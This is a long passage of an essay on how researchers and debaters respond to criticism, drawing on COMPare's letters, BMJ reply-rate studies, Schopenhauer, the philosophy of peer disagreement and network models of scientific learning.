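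Readers of the post replied that people mostly use these phrases for social reasons, for instance because the other person has become aggressive. One suggested that people who often hear them should consider whether they are unpleasant to argue with. Another described "fogging", which means saying "you could be right" without contesting the argument or changing one's mind. This sounds like an acknowledgement but doesn't grant that any particular objection has merit.

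People can also write a long reply about something else. *COMPare* sent journals letters about trials that had failed to report their planned outcomes correctly. One team replied that 13 authors and 44 collaborators had given almost a decade to their trial. Another defended recruiting 691 patients instead of the planned 600, which nobody had criticised. About three weeks later, this team accepted that it had "failed to be entirely transparent".

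**Attacking the critic.** One team told readers of the BMJ, a medical journal, that the COMPare researchers had paid for their project themselves and had placed themselves outside the research community. Neither remark helps readers find out whether the team left outcomes out of its paper. In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, Aikin (2025) asks how such an obvious fallacy could persuade anyone, and whether it sometimes matters who is speaking. It hardly mattered here, because readers could compare the paper with the trial's public registration themselves.

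**Treating the criticism as a symptom.** Suber's summary, quoted in Pw201's wiki entry *Logical Rudeness*, describes several ways a theory can excuse its supporters from answering criticism. They may apply a theory of error or insanity to anyone who disagrees. Or they may treat the criticism as behaviour to explain, as when a psychoanalyst tells a sceptic that his doubts are a form of resistance. The tutoring researcher would do this if she answered the question about the waiting list by explaining that economists feel threatened by education research.

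Suber also describes supporters who won't let a critic step outside the theory to discuss it. For example, someone who believes that every argument is a bid for power can dismiss a counterexample as just another bid for power, and can dismiss any other objection the same way. Suber points out that such replies protect only the believer from having to give in, and that the theory can still be refuted.

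**Quietly weakening the claim.** Yudkowsky's example is a believer who first defends a God who answers prayers and, when pressed, talks about the impersonal beauty of the universe as if that had been the subject all along. The researcher could similarly switch from "the programme raises maths scores" to "the programme gives children a chance to enjoy maths". This would be a concession if she said she was giving up the stronger claim. Otherwise, her colleague has prepared a refutation of something she no longer defends, and the head teacher may still remember the stronger claim.

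One reader of *Logical Rudeness* prefers to let people back down silently, because forcing them to admit defeat makes them fight back and can undo the progress. Another replied that people who never feel defeated tend to drift back to their original claim. The first had seen people drift back only part of the way, unless a political party or a religion was influencing them. Both relied on their own experience of arguing.

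**Offering a reason that is not one's real reason.** Suppose the researcher says the waiting list was too short, but she is really convinced because she watched children grow more confident. If her colleague found a longer list, she would think of another objection. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from switching back and forth, since the real reason may never come up. He asks people to give their most important reason first, so that critics don't waste effort on reasons that don't matter.

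It is difficult to show that someone is using an excuse to avoid acknowledging a criticism. In one of COMPare's cases, the authors said a word limit had kept them from fully describing two of their three planned primary outcomes, but their paper reported 16 unplanned outcomes. The word limit can hardly be the whole explanation, though the authors may have believed it was.

**Some authors accept the point but deny that it matters.** Several teams told COMPare that misreported outcomes were unimportant if the main results stood. That is sometimes true, and an author who shows why has answered the criticism. But these teams were asking readers to trust their judgement about which omissions were harmless, and readers can't check that judgement without the full list of outcomes.

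The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected many versions of this move in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to forecast political events and went back to them once the outcome was known. Those who had been wrong said, among other things, that:

- the conditions on which the forecast depended had not been met
- an outside shock had upset everything
- the predicted event had almost happened
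- it would still happen, only later
- politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much
- theirs had been the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse
- something improbable had simply happened

For example, some experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power said that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

Any of these could be true of a particular forecast. Tetlock was suspicious because experts mostly said such things when they had been wrong. Experts whose forecasts came true seldom said they had nearly been wrong, although near misses should happen in both directions.

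### Where the schemes overlap

Most of Suber's types fit into Gillespie's middle layer because they involve denying that the critic deserves an answer. Tetlock's experts belong in the last layer because they admitted that the event had not gone as they predicted and then limited the damage to their theories. Yudkowsky's examples are harder to place. Switching from the waiting list to the teachers' ratings avoids the objection at that moment, but it also limits how much the objection weakens the claim over the whole conversation.

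The schemes also differ in what an observer needs to know to apply them. A transcript can show that a speaker dropped a reason and later returned to it, but not that a reason wasn't the speaker's real one. Suber's definition of logical rudeness is narrower than Yudkowsky's. It doesn't cover the researcher who switches reasons, because her theory of tutoring doesn't excuse her from answering anyone.

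People can misuse any of these lists. Suber observed that a rude reply does not make a theory false, and that dismissing opponents because they are rude is also a way of not answering them. If the colleague dismissed the researcher's reply as defensive, he would be ignoring what might have been a good point about the length of the waiting list.

Gillespie considers the audience important because listeners can question the legitimacy of a speaker's view by calling out a tactic, or quietly support the view by letting the tactic pass. But an alert audience encourages subtler tactics. If everyone at a seminar has learned to spot personal attacks, a researcher who wants to evade a question will do better with a technical remark about sample size.

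### How often authors answer their critics

Medical journals make it unusually easy to see whether authors replied to criticism, because they publish the criticism next to the papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that authors are obliged to respond to substantive criticism, according to *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus*.

Gøtzsche and colleagues (2010), in *Adequacy of authors' replies to criticism raised in electronic letters*, looked at 350 research papers published in the BMJ from October 2005 to September 2007. Readers had raised substantive criticism of 105 of the papers (30 percent) on the journal's website, meaning that they described a problem that could make the research invalid or less reliable. The papers' authors had replied in 47 of these cases (45 percent).

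Two editors rated how serious each criticism was, from minor to major. The average was 2.2 both for criticisms that authors answered and for those they didn't. This counts against the explanations that authors mostly ignored weak criticisms or mostly avoided damaging ones, since either would have made the averages differ. Replies to serious criticisms were neither better nor worse than other replies.

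The critics rated the replies as less adequate than the editors did, with an average score of 2.3 against the editors' 1.4 (higher scores meant less adequate replies). Critics may be hard to satisfy, and editors may be inclined to think well of papers that a journal chose to publish, so the replies' actual adequacy could be anywhere between the two scores. An author may well think she has dealt with an objection that her critic thinks she dodged.

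Schriger and Altman (2010), in *Inadequate post-publication review of medical research*, wrote that the BMJ result agreed with the few earlier studies. In one 2002 study, Richard Horton, then editor of The Lancet, examined the letters that followed three trials of treatments for high blood pressure. According to *Letters to the editor in response to studies of guns*, he wanted to know how far later treatment guidelines had taken up the letters' recommendations. Horton argued that the letters identified important weaknesses in the trials, and that guideline writers should take them into account.

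Other studies have found higher reply rates. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of 2,066 articles published in 2018, of which only 39 had received a published critique, with 58 critiques in total. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) studied a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and lets authors respond before deciding which papers to accept.

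| What authors received | Share who replied |
|---|---|
| Substantive criticism on the BMJ's website, 2005 to 2007 | 45% (47 of 105) |
| Published letters from COMPare about misreported trials | 87% (20 of 23) |
| Published critiques of articles from 2018, mostly letters | 76% (44 of 58) |
| Reviews at the machine-learning conference, 2024 | 80% |
| Reviews at the machine-learning conference, 2025 | 73% |

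The setting probably explains some of the difference. Hardwicke and colleagues found that authors answered formal letters and commentaries more often than website comments, and the BMJ criticisms were all website comments. Conference authors have a strong reason to answer because reviewers can still change their scores. Reviewers took part in the discussion of only 40 percent of reviews in 2024 and 51 percent in 2025, so they failed to respond more often than the authors they criticised.

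Authors may reply to a criticism and still not acknowledge it. In 41 of the 44 replies that Hardwicke and colleagues found, the authors said that their main claims were unchanged. Only two of the 58 critiques led to a correction. These figures don't show how often authors dismissed valid criticism, because the researchers didn't judge whether the authors were right. The critiques also often gave authors little to respond to, since the typical critique was about 250 words long and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis.

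COMPare is more informative because its letters concerned a matter of fact, whether a trial had reported its planned outcomes. Eight of the 20 teams that replied clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, but only two of them did so without caveats or further doubtful statements. Three other teams apologised for not updating the public registration to match their paper, when the problem was that they had not disclosed in the paper that they had departed from the original plan. Journals corrected only one of the 58 misreported trials, though they had declined to publish 35 of the letters, so most teams never had a public criticism to answer.

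COMPare's analysts suggest that some researchers' replies to COMPare's criticism were "motivated misunderstandings". The researchers may not fully understand the reporting rules, may not care to learn them, and may only want to get through one round of public criticism. They could reasonably expect such replies to work, because journals seldom printed COMPare's answers to them.

Authors rarely ignore criticism when an editor still has to accept their paper. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* found that authors changed their manuscripts in response to 82 percent of reviewers' comments and explained most of their refusals, leaving about 4 percent of comments with neither a change nor an explanation. But they made changes in response to 92 percent of comments about the writing and only 37 percent of suggestions for extra or alternative analyses. *ReviewMap* (2026),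 a scheme for classifying peer-review comments and possible replies, separates conceding a substantive criticism from accepting a surface-level correction such as a typing error. Counting both as the same kind of change would make authors look more open to criticism than they are.

### What silence can and can't show

The most recent large collection of replies comes from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Dubois, Guaspare and Maddi's *Post-Publication Critique as Public Accountability for Science* analysed 8,121 first responses that authors posted there between 2013 and 2025. Some authors only acknowledged the comment, some denied that it was relevant, and others discussed it constructively. A collection of replies can't show how many authors never replied, and not every criticism deserves an answer. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, two researchers who studied how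 journals reacted to PubPeer comments warned that an unknown number of the complaints may be unfounded.

Some authors may not know that anyone has criticised them. Under *Supp3 data dictionary*, the coding rules for a set of papers discussed on PubPeer, coders treated ignoring a serious problem as a bad sign, on the grounds that a reputable researcher would not do so. They made an exception if the record showed no email address for the authors, because PubPeer normally alerts authors by email.

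Researchers also ignore messages that contain no criticism. For *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, a team trying to reproduce published results emailed 150 authors to check its assumptions about their methods. Of these, 53 percent answered, 33 percent did not answer after three attempts, and 13 percent of the emails never arrived. About a quarter of those who answered did not address the assumptions. A private email is different from a public comment, so the non-response rate isn't an exact baseline for the BMJ's 45 percent, but it suggests that much of the silence there had little to do with being criticised.

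Authors may not reply to a criticism because they are short of time, or because they think a reply would only draw attention to a critic with little credibility. *When you're criticised* describes the second as a good reason to stay quiet. Authors may also expect that ignoring the criticism will do them no harm. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, studied more than 3,000 published critical letters and found no evidence that the letters affected how often other researchers cited the criticised papers.

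Silence can even mean agreement. One reader of *Logical Rudeness* admitted to sometimes not answering counterarguments because they were good and there seemed to be nothing to add. To that reader, a comment that said only "you could be right, I need to think about this more" would have felt empty, but another reader replied that it wouldn't be.

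## When refusing to concede is reasonable

There are good arguments for asking for more time to think about an objection instead of conceding immediately. Schopenhauer gives the best-known one in *The Art of Controversy*, also translated as *The Art of Being Right* (in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, 2004 edition).

### Holding out for a better argument

Schopenhauer thinks that people who refuse to concede may care about the truth when they first make a claim, but argue out of vanity once somebody seems to refute it. He calls this dishonest, yet adds that it "has something to be said for it". An objection can defeat a person's argument for a claim even though the claim is true and there is a better argument for it that she hasn't thought of yet. People therefore make it a rule to attack an objection even when it looks sound, hoping to think of a flaw in it as the dispute goes on.

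The tutoring researcher might be in this position. Suppose she finds out a week after the seminar that most families on the waiting list had hired private tutors. Her colleague's comparison would then have been a poor test of her programme, and she would have been wrong to withdraw her claim at the seminar.

Schopenhauer also argues that a person who gives way as soon as her opponent seems right can't expect the same in return, so she will lose arguments she should have won. His translator warns that much of the essay is ironic, so he may not have meant all of this as advice.

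The ancient philosopher Epicurus thought that the loser of an argument gains from it. As Cardiff University's *Epicurus on Losing Arguments* explains the idea, a person who runs out of replies and revises her view should end up with a better one, provided that the winning reasons hold up when examined. But few people can examine an argument properly while they are losing it. A reader of a post on the economics site Econlib (2020) suggests that this is because people quickly notice when an argument conflicts with something they believe, but take longer to work out which of their other beliefs would have to change. This reader expects to change their mind later, in the shower or on the way to work.

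### How much it means to have no answer

Being unable to answer an objection is still evidence against a claim, and the evidence gets stronger the longer a person has looked for an answer. Suppose researchers meet an objection they can't answer on the spot in 50 percent of seminars when their claim is true and in 80 percent when it is false. A researcher who began 80 percent confident should then drop only to 71 percent when she can't answer an objection on the spot (starting odds of 4 to 1, multiplied by 0.5/0.8, give 2.5 to 1). Suppose also that a week later, researchers still have no answer after 10 percent of all seminars where the claim was true and 70 percent of those where it was false. If she still has no answer by then, her confidence should have fallen from 80 percent to 36 percent.

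Schopenhauer's argument therefore gives her a reason to wait, but not a reason to hold the claim just as firmly next month. She can also wait without bluffing, by saying "I don't have an answer to that yet, but I'm not ready to give up the claim."

In 2025, two members of LessWrong argued about whether people should keep defending a position against an apparently convincing argument and reconsider it afterwards. One, defending Schopenhauer, held that this is often "normatively correct". The other agreed that people can concede too early, and that stubbornness followed by reflection often turns out well, but thought that this made the stubbornness understandable rather than right.

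A defender of Schopenhauer argued that a discussion can't continue if people stop to think whenever an argument looks good, and that the audience would lose the chance to hear each position from someone who believes it. An objector replied that the audience needs a thorough examination of the arguments, whoever provides it. Lawyers may argue for one side because a judge or jury weighs both, but people in an ordinary discussion don't have that role. Someone who has no honest reply on one point should say so, and can then go on to points where she does have an honest reply.

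The objector used an imaginary card game to show why honest people might be afraid to admit a good point. There are 20 cards, each marked A or B, and each doubles the odds in favour of its letter. A player who starts undecided sees three cards, all marked A, which makes the odds 8 to 1 in favour of A. An opponent then shows her four cards, all marked B. If the opponent happened to find those four, they count in full, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of B. But if the opponent has seen the whole pack and is showing her every B in it, the other 16 cards must all be As, and the odds are 4,096 to 1 in favour of A.

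Real opponents are usually somewhere in between. An audience that trusts a partisan's selection as much as an honest player's will lean too far towards the partisan, so conceding points to someone who never concedes any can do harm. The objector thought that audiences can often tell the difference, and that they take a person's resistance more seriously if she admits good points at other times. Schopenhauer's defender thought that people who try to guess what an opponent is hiding tend to get fooled.

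They eventually agreed that a debater should admit when she has no reply, but not on whether being stuck should always lower her confidence. Schopenhauer's defender said that it need not, for example if the argument resembles many bad ones she has already examined. In that case the likelihood ratio may indeed be close to 1. But a researcher who has never thought about her waiting list can't claim that.

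Another option is to stop arguing. In the Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan recalls that he used to never back down, partly because he didn't want to look stupid. Outside public debates, he now argues only with people who follow certain rules, such as staying calm and taking nothing personally. This probably saves him a lot of time, but it also lets him decide which critics deserve an answer. One reader objected that the people most affected by an issue often find it hardest to discuss calmly, and may know things that others don't.

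### When two equally good judges disagree

Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, disagreement between epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Conciliationists think that when two peers learn they disagree, both should become less confident, while defenders of steadfastness think a peer may sometimes keep her view.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends the equal weight view, a strong form of conciliationism, with a story about horse races. Two friends think they are equally good at judging close finishes, but each is confident that a different horse won. If one of them could reasonably give herself a 70 percent chance of being right, then after a hundred such disagreements she would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude that she was the better judge. She would reach this conclusion without learning who won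 any of the races, just by comparing their verdicts and assuming that most of the mistakes were her friend's. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that she should have put her chance at 50 percent.

Elga allows people to stay confident when the other person's answer seems crazy. In an example from David Christensen, who is also sympathetic to conciliationism, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The friend who got $28 can stay confident because, even before doing the sum, she would have expected to be right if the other answer looked absurd. But if her friend finds $28 equally absurd, and each of them has been wrong in about half of their past disputes of this kind, she should go back to being 50 percent confident in her answer.

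The equal weight view seems to leave people with hardly any opinions on controversial subjects. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents on these subjects as peers. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. This reply lets people keep their convictions, but it also makes critics easy to dismiss. The tutoring researcher could decide that economists are wrong about education in general, and then feel no need to take any economist's doubts seriously.

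The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends steadfastness in an early paper, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, where he denies that known disagreement is a good reason for scepticism. Many philosophers disagree with him, which he finds somewhat unsettling, but he thinks it wouldn't bother him if he were more rational. As Elga describes this early view, whoever has judged the evidence correctly may stick to her conclusion, and the other person should change their mind. The difficulty is that both think they have judged it correctly.

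Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, argues that both the original evidence and peers' opinions matter. He objects that under the equal weight view, two people who had both misread the evidence could make their beliefs reasonable just by splitting the difference. It is also unclear how to express equal weight in numbers. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, argue that several obvious ways of doing so with probabilities don't work.

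*Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* (Everett, 2015) suggests that people who want to believe whatever is most probably true should take their peers' opinions into account and suspend belief, while those who want to rely only on objective evidence and argument should keep their own view, even if it is then less likely to be true. The researcher could pursue both aims by arguing for her own reading of the data in the seminar, but telling a head teacher who is thinking of buying the programme that a competent colleague doubts it.

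Whichever of these views is right, she still has to consider the waiting list. The views are about how to respond to the fact that somebody disagrees, but her colleague has also given her a reason she can examine.

A person can also respond sensibly and still end up with an unreasonable belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of Jack, who hears a bump in the night and decides that there is an intruder, although he has three cats and two dogs. He finds nobody upstairs and infers that the intruder is downstairs. This follows from what he already believed, but he had no good reason to think there was an intruder. Similarly, the researcher may be right that one short waiting list shouldn't change her mind much, and still have been far too confident to begin with.

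### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

In experiments, people scrutinise evidence more closely when they don't like it. Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that this extra scrutiny can be rational, and contrasts it with a kind of dogmatism that is not.

The dogmatism comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose the researcher has good reason to believe her programme works. If it does work, any evidence that it doesn't is misleading. It makes sense to ignore misleading evidence, so it seems she can ignore the waiting list without looking at it.

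Gilbert Harman, another philosopher, explained the flaw in this reasoning. She can call contrary evidence misleading only while she has good reason for her belief. Hearing about the waiting list may leave her without good enough reason to think the programme works, and then she can't use that belief to dismiss what she heard. Kelly adds that a dogmatist's opinions depend on luck, because if two equally reliable experts disagreed, she would believe whichever one she asked first.

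Kelly makes the same objection to people who merely discount contrary evidence because of what they already believe. But it need not apply to someone who doubts a surprising study by following the rules of probability, which give the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. When a new result conflicts with an old one, following those rules makes her less confident in both. If the researcher doubts the waiting list because of her pilot study, she should also trust the pilot study less.

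To explain how scrutiny differs from dogmatism, Kelly imagines Socrates offering an argument for the immortality of the soul to Cebes, who doesn't believe in it. Cebes would be dogmatic if he rejected the argument only because he thought its conclusion was false. But suppose his disbelief leads him to examine the argument carefully, and he finds that one of its words changes meaning halfway through. He now has a good reason to reject the argument, and that reason would be just as good if a believer in immortality had found it.

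People can occasionally reject an argument reasonably without finding its flaw. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that motion is impossible, and Kelly thinks his contemporaries were justified in concluding that he had made a mistake, even if they couldn't identify it. But they had far better evidence that things move than anyone has that a tutoring programme works.

Kelly points out that scientists also put more effort into explaining results that conflict with their theories than results that fit them. Explaining them can change how much they should count. If the researcher realises that the children on the waiting list may have improved because they had private tutors, their improvement is weaker evidence against her programme.

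However, Kelly thinks that people who know they have this habit should correct for it. He imagines hearing about a man, Leopold, from someone who passes on only the bad news. Thinking badly of Leopold is reasonable until one learns that the good news was left out. Someone who looks harder for flaws in unwelcome studies gets a similarly one-sided picture. The researcher can keep every sound objection to the waiting list, but she should expect that an equally determined search would also find problems with her pilot study.

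### A game in which changing one's mind has a cost

In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), Handfield, Garcia and colleagues use a game to study debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. In the smallest version, two debaters discuss three claims, each of which is either true or false. Each debater starts at a random one of the eight possible positions.

At each step, a randomly chosen debater makes an argument that rules out one or more positions. For example, "p, therefore q" rules out any position on which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position is ruled out must move to the nearest remaining one, changing as few opinions as possible.

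The debaters choose what kind of arguments to make. They can build them from statements that they accept or reject themselves, or from statements that their opponent accepts or rejects. This gives 16 strategies, some of which are much more likely than others to force somebody to change position. For example, a "bold" debater may argue from things she believes to a conclusion she rejects, and so refute herself. Debaters can also refuse to take part, which ends the debate for both. Their payoff is:

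payoff = truth weight × number of true beliefs at the end − number of changes of opinion

The truth weight is the number of changes a debater would accept to gain one true belief. If it is low, the stable outcome is usually that both debaters refuse to debate, and each is right about half of the claims on average. If it is high and debates are short, both argue boldly. At intermediate weights, one debater often argues boldly while the other plays safer and benefits from the first one's efforts. When debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, refusing to debate is the best choice much more often, because an argument may then rule out the truth.

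These results don't show that reluctance is rational, since the researchers built reluctance into the payoff. They defend it separately by pointing out that a refutation shows that a position is wrong, but not which other position is right. Suppose a debater is right about two of the three claims, and the first argument rules out her position. She can move to any of three positions by changing one opinion. One is the truth, but either of the other two would leave her right about only one claim. If she picks at random, she has a two in three chance of becoming less accurate.

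But a debater doesn't know how accurate she is to begin with. Averaged over all seven wrong positions, a first refutation increases her accuracy by one seventh of a true belief. On its own, the move would therefore be worth making if her truth weight were above seven.

The game gives debaters a reason to be careful about which position they adopt next, but not to keep one that someone has refuted. A refuted debater always changes position, so debaters can avoid changing only by choosing safer arguments or refusing to debate. Similarly, the tutoring researcher could accept that the children's improvement over the year proves nothing about the programme, without yet deciding whether it works.

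### "You're being defensive"

Suppose the researcher says she has no answer yet, and her colleague calls her defensive. The colleague may be doing what the writer C. S. Lewis called "Bulverism" in the 1940s, which is assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining what made them so silly. Lewis named it after Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary man who discovered the method at age five. Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

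Lewis also imagines a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a lot of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check his sums, because studying his psychology can't settle it. Asking what led him astray makes sense only if the sums are wrong.

The colleague may be right about how the researcher feels, but his remark doesn't strengthen his point about the waiting list. It may also turn the discussion to her character. Schopenhauer's last and crudest trick for people losing an argument is to leave the subject and attack the opponent. An online philosophy forum member who posts as schopenhauer1 says this is probably the trick they see most.

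The charge of defensiveness is hard to rebut because almost any response seems to confirm it. If she denies it or explains herself at length, she sounds defensive, and if she goes quiet, she seems to be avoiding the issue. But a response that nearly everyone would give, defensive or not, is very weak evidence. If 95 percent of defensive people and 90 percent of others would deny the charge, her denial multiplies the odds that she is defensive by only 1.06. She will probably do best to leave her feelings aside and go back to discussing the waiting list.

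Someone who refuses to concede may be both defensive and right. Kelly mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to find flaws in arguments that people lack knowledge or free will, because he valued being able to conclude that they have both. If this desire led him to a real flaw, his objection was as good as if it had come from a sceptic who wanted the argument to succeed.

Her motives, like a critic's, matter mainly to listeners who can't check the point themselves. A head teacher who can't check it could reasonably trust her assurances less, but shouldn't treat her defensiveness as evidence that the programme fails unless there is reason to think that people get more defensive about false claims than about true ones.

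### Signs that an observer can check

Observers can learn more from how she deals with the criticism than from her tone. They could start by asking her to restate the criticism to her colleague's satisfaction. For example, she might say, "You think the children would have improved anyway, because the ones who never got in did about as well." If she answers a different point, she may not have taken in the objection. But a skilled debater can restate an objection perfectly without giving it any weight, and a nervous speaker may fail to restate one that she will later consider carefully.

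Another test is whether she applies the same standard to evidence she likes. If she says twelve children are too few, someone can ask how many were in her pilot study. A double standard is a bad sign, though she may have good reasons to treat the studies differently, such as having assigned places in the pilot by lottery. If both studies are weak, she may pass this test by criticising both and still be far too confident in the programme.

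Someone can ask her what would change her mind. A good answer would be that she will drop the claim if children who win a place by lottery do no better than those who lose. A less honest speaker could name a study that nobody will run, or find an excuse when the result arrives, as many of Tetlock's experts did. A reasonable person may also have no single test to offer. If several earlier trials had made her 95 percent confident, she could truthfully say that no single result as strong as the waiting-list result would change her mind, because it would take three independent results of that strength to bring her below 50 percent (to about 23).

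The best sign that she was only putting off her answer is that she returns to the objection later. If she tells next week's seminar that she has checked the waiting list, or that she still has no answer, people can see that she used the time to think. But she may have spent the week persuading herself, like the debaters who came to believe their assigned side, and may return with a more polished defence. People who have left the seminar won't hear her answer, and she may forget or be too busy to give one. Observers can partly make up for this by watching how she treats other critics, as Caplan suggests doing before arguing with someone.

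Schopenhauer remarks that two people often have a heated argument and then go home, each having adopted the other's opinion. Unless one of them brings the subject up again, neither will learn that the other was persuaded.

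## How individual refusals affect what a community believes

Anyone who overheard that heated argument would still think both people held their original opinions. Most people who rely on research are in a similar position, because they seldom check claims themselves and have to go by what researchers say publicly.

### What onlookers learn when nobody concedes

Suppose the head teacher decides to trust any programme whose author has not conceded a criticism of it. How well this works depends on how readily authors concede. To illustrate with invented numbers, imagine that critics have challenged 100 programmes in each of two fields. In both fields, half of the criticisms are valid, and authors never concede an invalid one. Authors concede 90 percent of the valid criticisms in the candid field and 10 percent in the stubborn field.

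| Out of 100 criticised programmes | Candid field | Stubborn field |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticism, author concedes | 45 | 5 |
| Valid criticism, author does not concede | 5 | 45 |
| Invalid criticism, author does not concede | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that an unconceded criticism is valid | 9% (5 of 55) | 47% (45 of 95) |

Before hearing from the authors, the head teacher should put the chance that a criticism is valid at 50 percent. If an author in the candid field stays silent, the chance falls to 9 percent, so trusting silent authors works well there. In the stubborn field it falls only to 47 percent, so she learns almost nothing from silence.

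Authors with sound programmes also suffer in the stubborn field, because nobody can tell them apart from the 45 who should have conceded. The head teacher does worst if she mistakes a stubborn field for a candid one, because she will then think that about one in eleven of the programmes whose authors did not concede has a serious fault, when nearly half of them do.

In practice, silence is harder to interpret. Some authors never see the criticism, and some concede to criticisms they think are wrong, as Bedeian's management scholars did. An author may also answer with reasons that the head teacher can check, and she would learn much more from those than from the lack of a concession. But authors in the BMJ ignored serious criticisms about as often as minor ones, so readers could have learned little from their silence.

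### How a group can settle on the wrong answer

In this calculation, silence misleads the head teacher but doesn't affect the research. In practice, researchers influence one another, and their beliefs affect what evidence they collect next. Philosophers study this with network models, which are computer simulations of researchers, called agents, who share evidence. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later adapted it to science.

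Imagine that the agents are choosing between two ways of teaching fractions. Everyone knows that the old method works for half of all children. The new one is in fact slightly better, but the agents think it could equally be slightly worse. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. Each agent has some degree of confidence that the new method is better. The first values are random.
2. Each agent uses whichever method she thinks is better on a number of children, and counts the successes.
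3. Agents report their results to everyone they are connected to.
4. Everyone updates their confidence by Bayes' rule, using their own results and the ones they have heard.

The agents already know how well the old method works, so they learn nothing by using it. If a run of bad luck leads them all to believe that the new method is worse, they all stop using it, and nobody collects the evidence that would show their mistake.

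Zollman found that groups whose members talked less took longer to agree but more often agreed on the better option. He compared groups in which everyone heard every result with groups arranged in a circle, in which each agent heard only from two neighbours. When everyone hears about an unlucky result with a new method at once, they may all give up on it together. In a circle, a few agents don't hear about the result, so they keep using the method and eventually win the others over.

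Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. After his report, most researchers dropped the old theory that bacteria cause ulcers and studied stomach acid instead. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about three decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it. Nobody had behaved unreasonably, but Zollman suggests that medicine might have found the answer sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it.

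He also tested stubbornness by giving agents strong opinions at the start. This too protected groups from giving up too soon. But when agents were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, and slow agreement helps only if the group eventually agrees.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. They found that poor communication helped only when the problem was very hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and two almost equally good options. In Zollman's simulations, one option worked 50 percent of the time and the other 50.1 percent. When the problem was easier, poor communication just slowed the group down.

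### When resisting evidence helps a group

Zollman's stubborn agents eventually accept all the evidence they hear. People who protect their beliefs may refuse some of it, and Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, explain a model of agents who do. When another agent reports a result, the listener works out how likely that result was, given what she already believed. She then accepts it with a certain probability:

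chance of accepting a result = (how likely she thought it was)^t

Here *t* measures how intolerant she is of surprises. If *t* is 0, she accepts every result. If she thought a result had a 10 percent chance, she accepts it 56 percent of the time when *t* is 0.25 and 32 percent of the time when *t* is 0.5. She always accepts her own results.

Groups of more intolerant agents were more likely to settle on the better option, though they took longer. Agents who already preferred it needed more evidence to abandon it, so they kept testing it longer, and their results eventually convinced the rest. As in Zollman's simulations, the two options were nearly equal. In a longer study from 2024, Gabriel and O'Connor found that on easier problems most groups got the right answer anyway, so intolerance barely improved their accuracy and still slowed them down.

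That study also showed how resistance can do harm. In one version, agents rejected every result they considered too unlikely, instead of accepting a few of them. Some agents then stopped influencing each other, and groups often split permanently into two camps. With a strict enough cut-off, fewer agents ended up with the right belief than in groups without the bias. The outcome depended on whether agents always had some chance of accepting an unwelcome result.

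The stubborn agents help the group because they keep testing an option that others are about to abandon, and report honestly what they find. The tutoring researcher would resemble them if she refused to give up on her programme and ran a proper trial of it, with places assigned by lottery. If she only changes the subject when somebody mentions the waiting list, she is just as stubborn but gives her colleagues no new evidence.

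The agents are also an imperfect model of a defensive person, because they have no self-image or reputation to protect. They reject whatever surprises them, which can include a result that makes their favourite option look better than expected. Gabriel and O'Connor's 2024 study tested a version closer to defensiveness, in which agents considered only which option a result supported and tended to reject results that favoured the option they thought was worse. A moderate amount of this bias also made groups more accurate.

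### Distrusting people who disagree

A group can split even if nobody resists unwelcome evidence as such. In the model of O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, agents judge a report by who sent it. The further the sender's opinion is from the listener's, the less sure the listener is that the reported result really occurred:

certainty that the result occurred = 1 − min(1, *d* × *m*) × (1 − *p*)

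The gap between the two agents' degrees of confidence is *d*, and *m* sets how quickly distrust grows with that gap. The probability the listener gave the result before hearing the report is *p*. If the two agents agree completely, *d* is 0 and the listener is certain that the result occurred. Once *d* × *m* reaches 1, she still gives the result probability *p*, so the report doesn't change her opinion. In between, her new opinion is a weighted average of what she would think if the result had occurred and what she would think if it had not.

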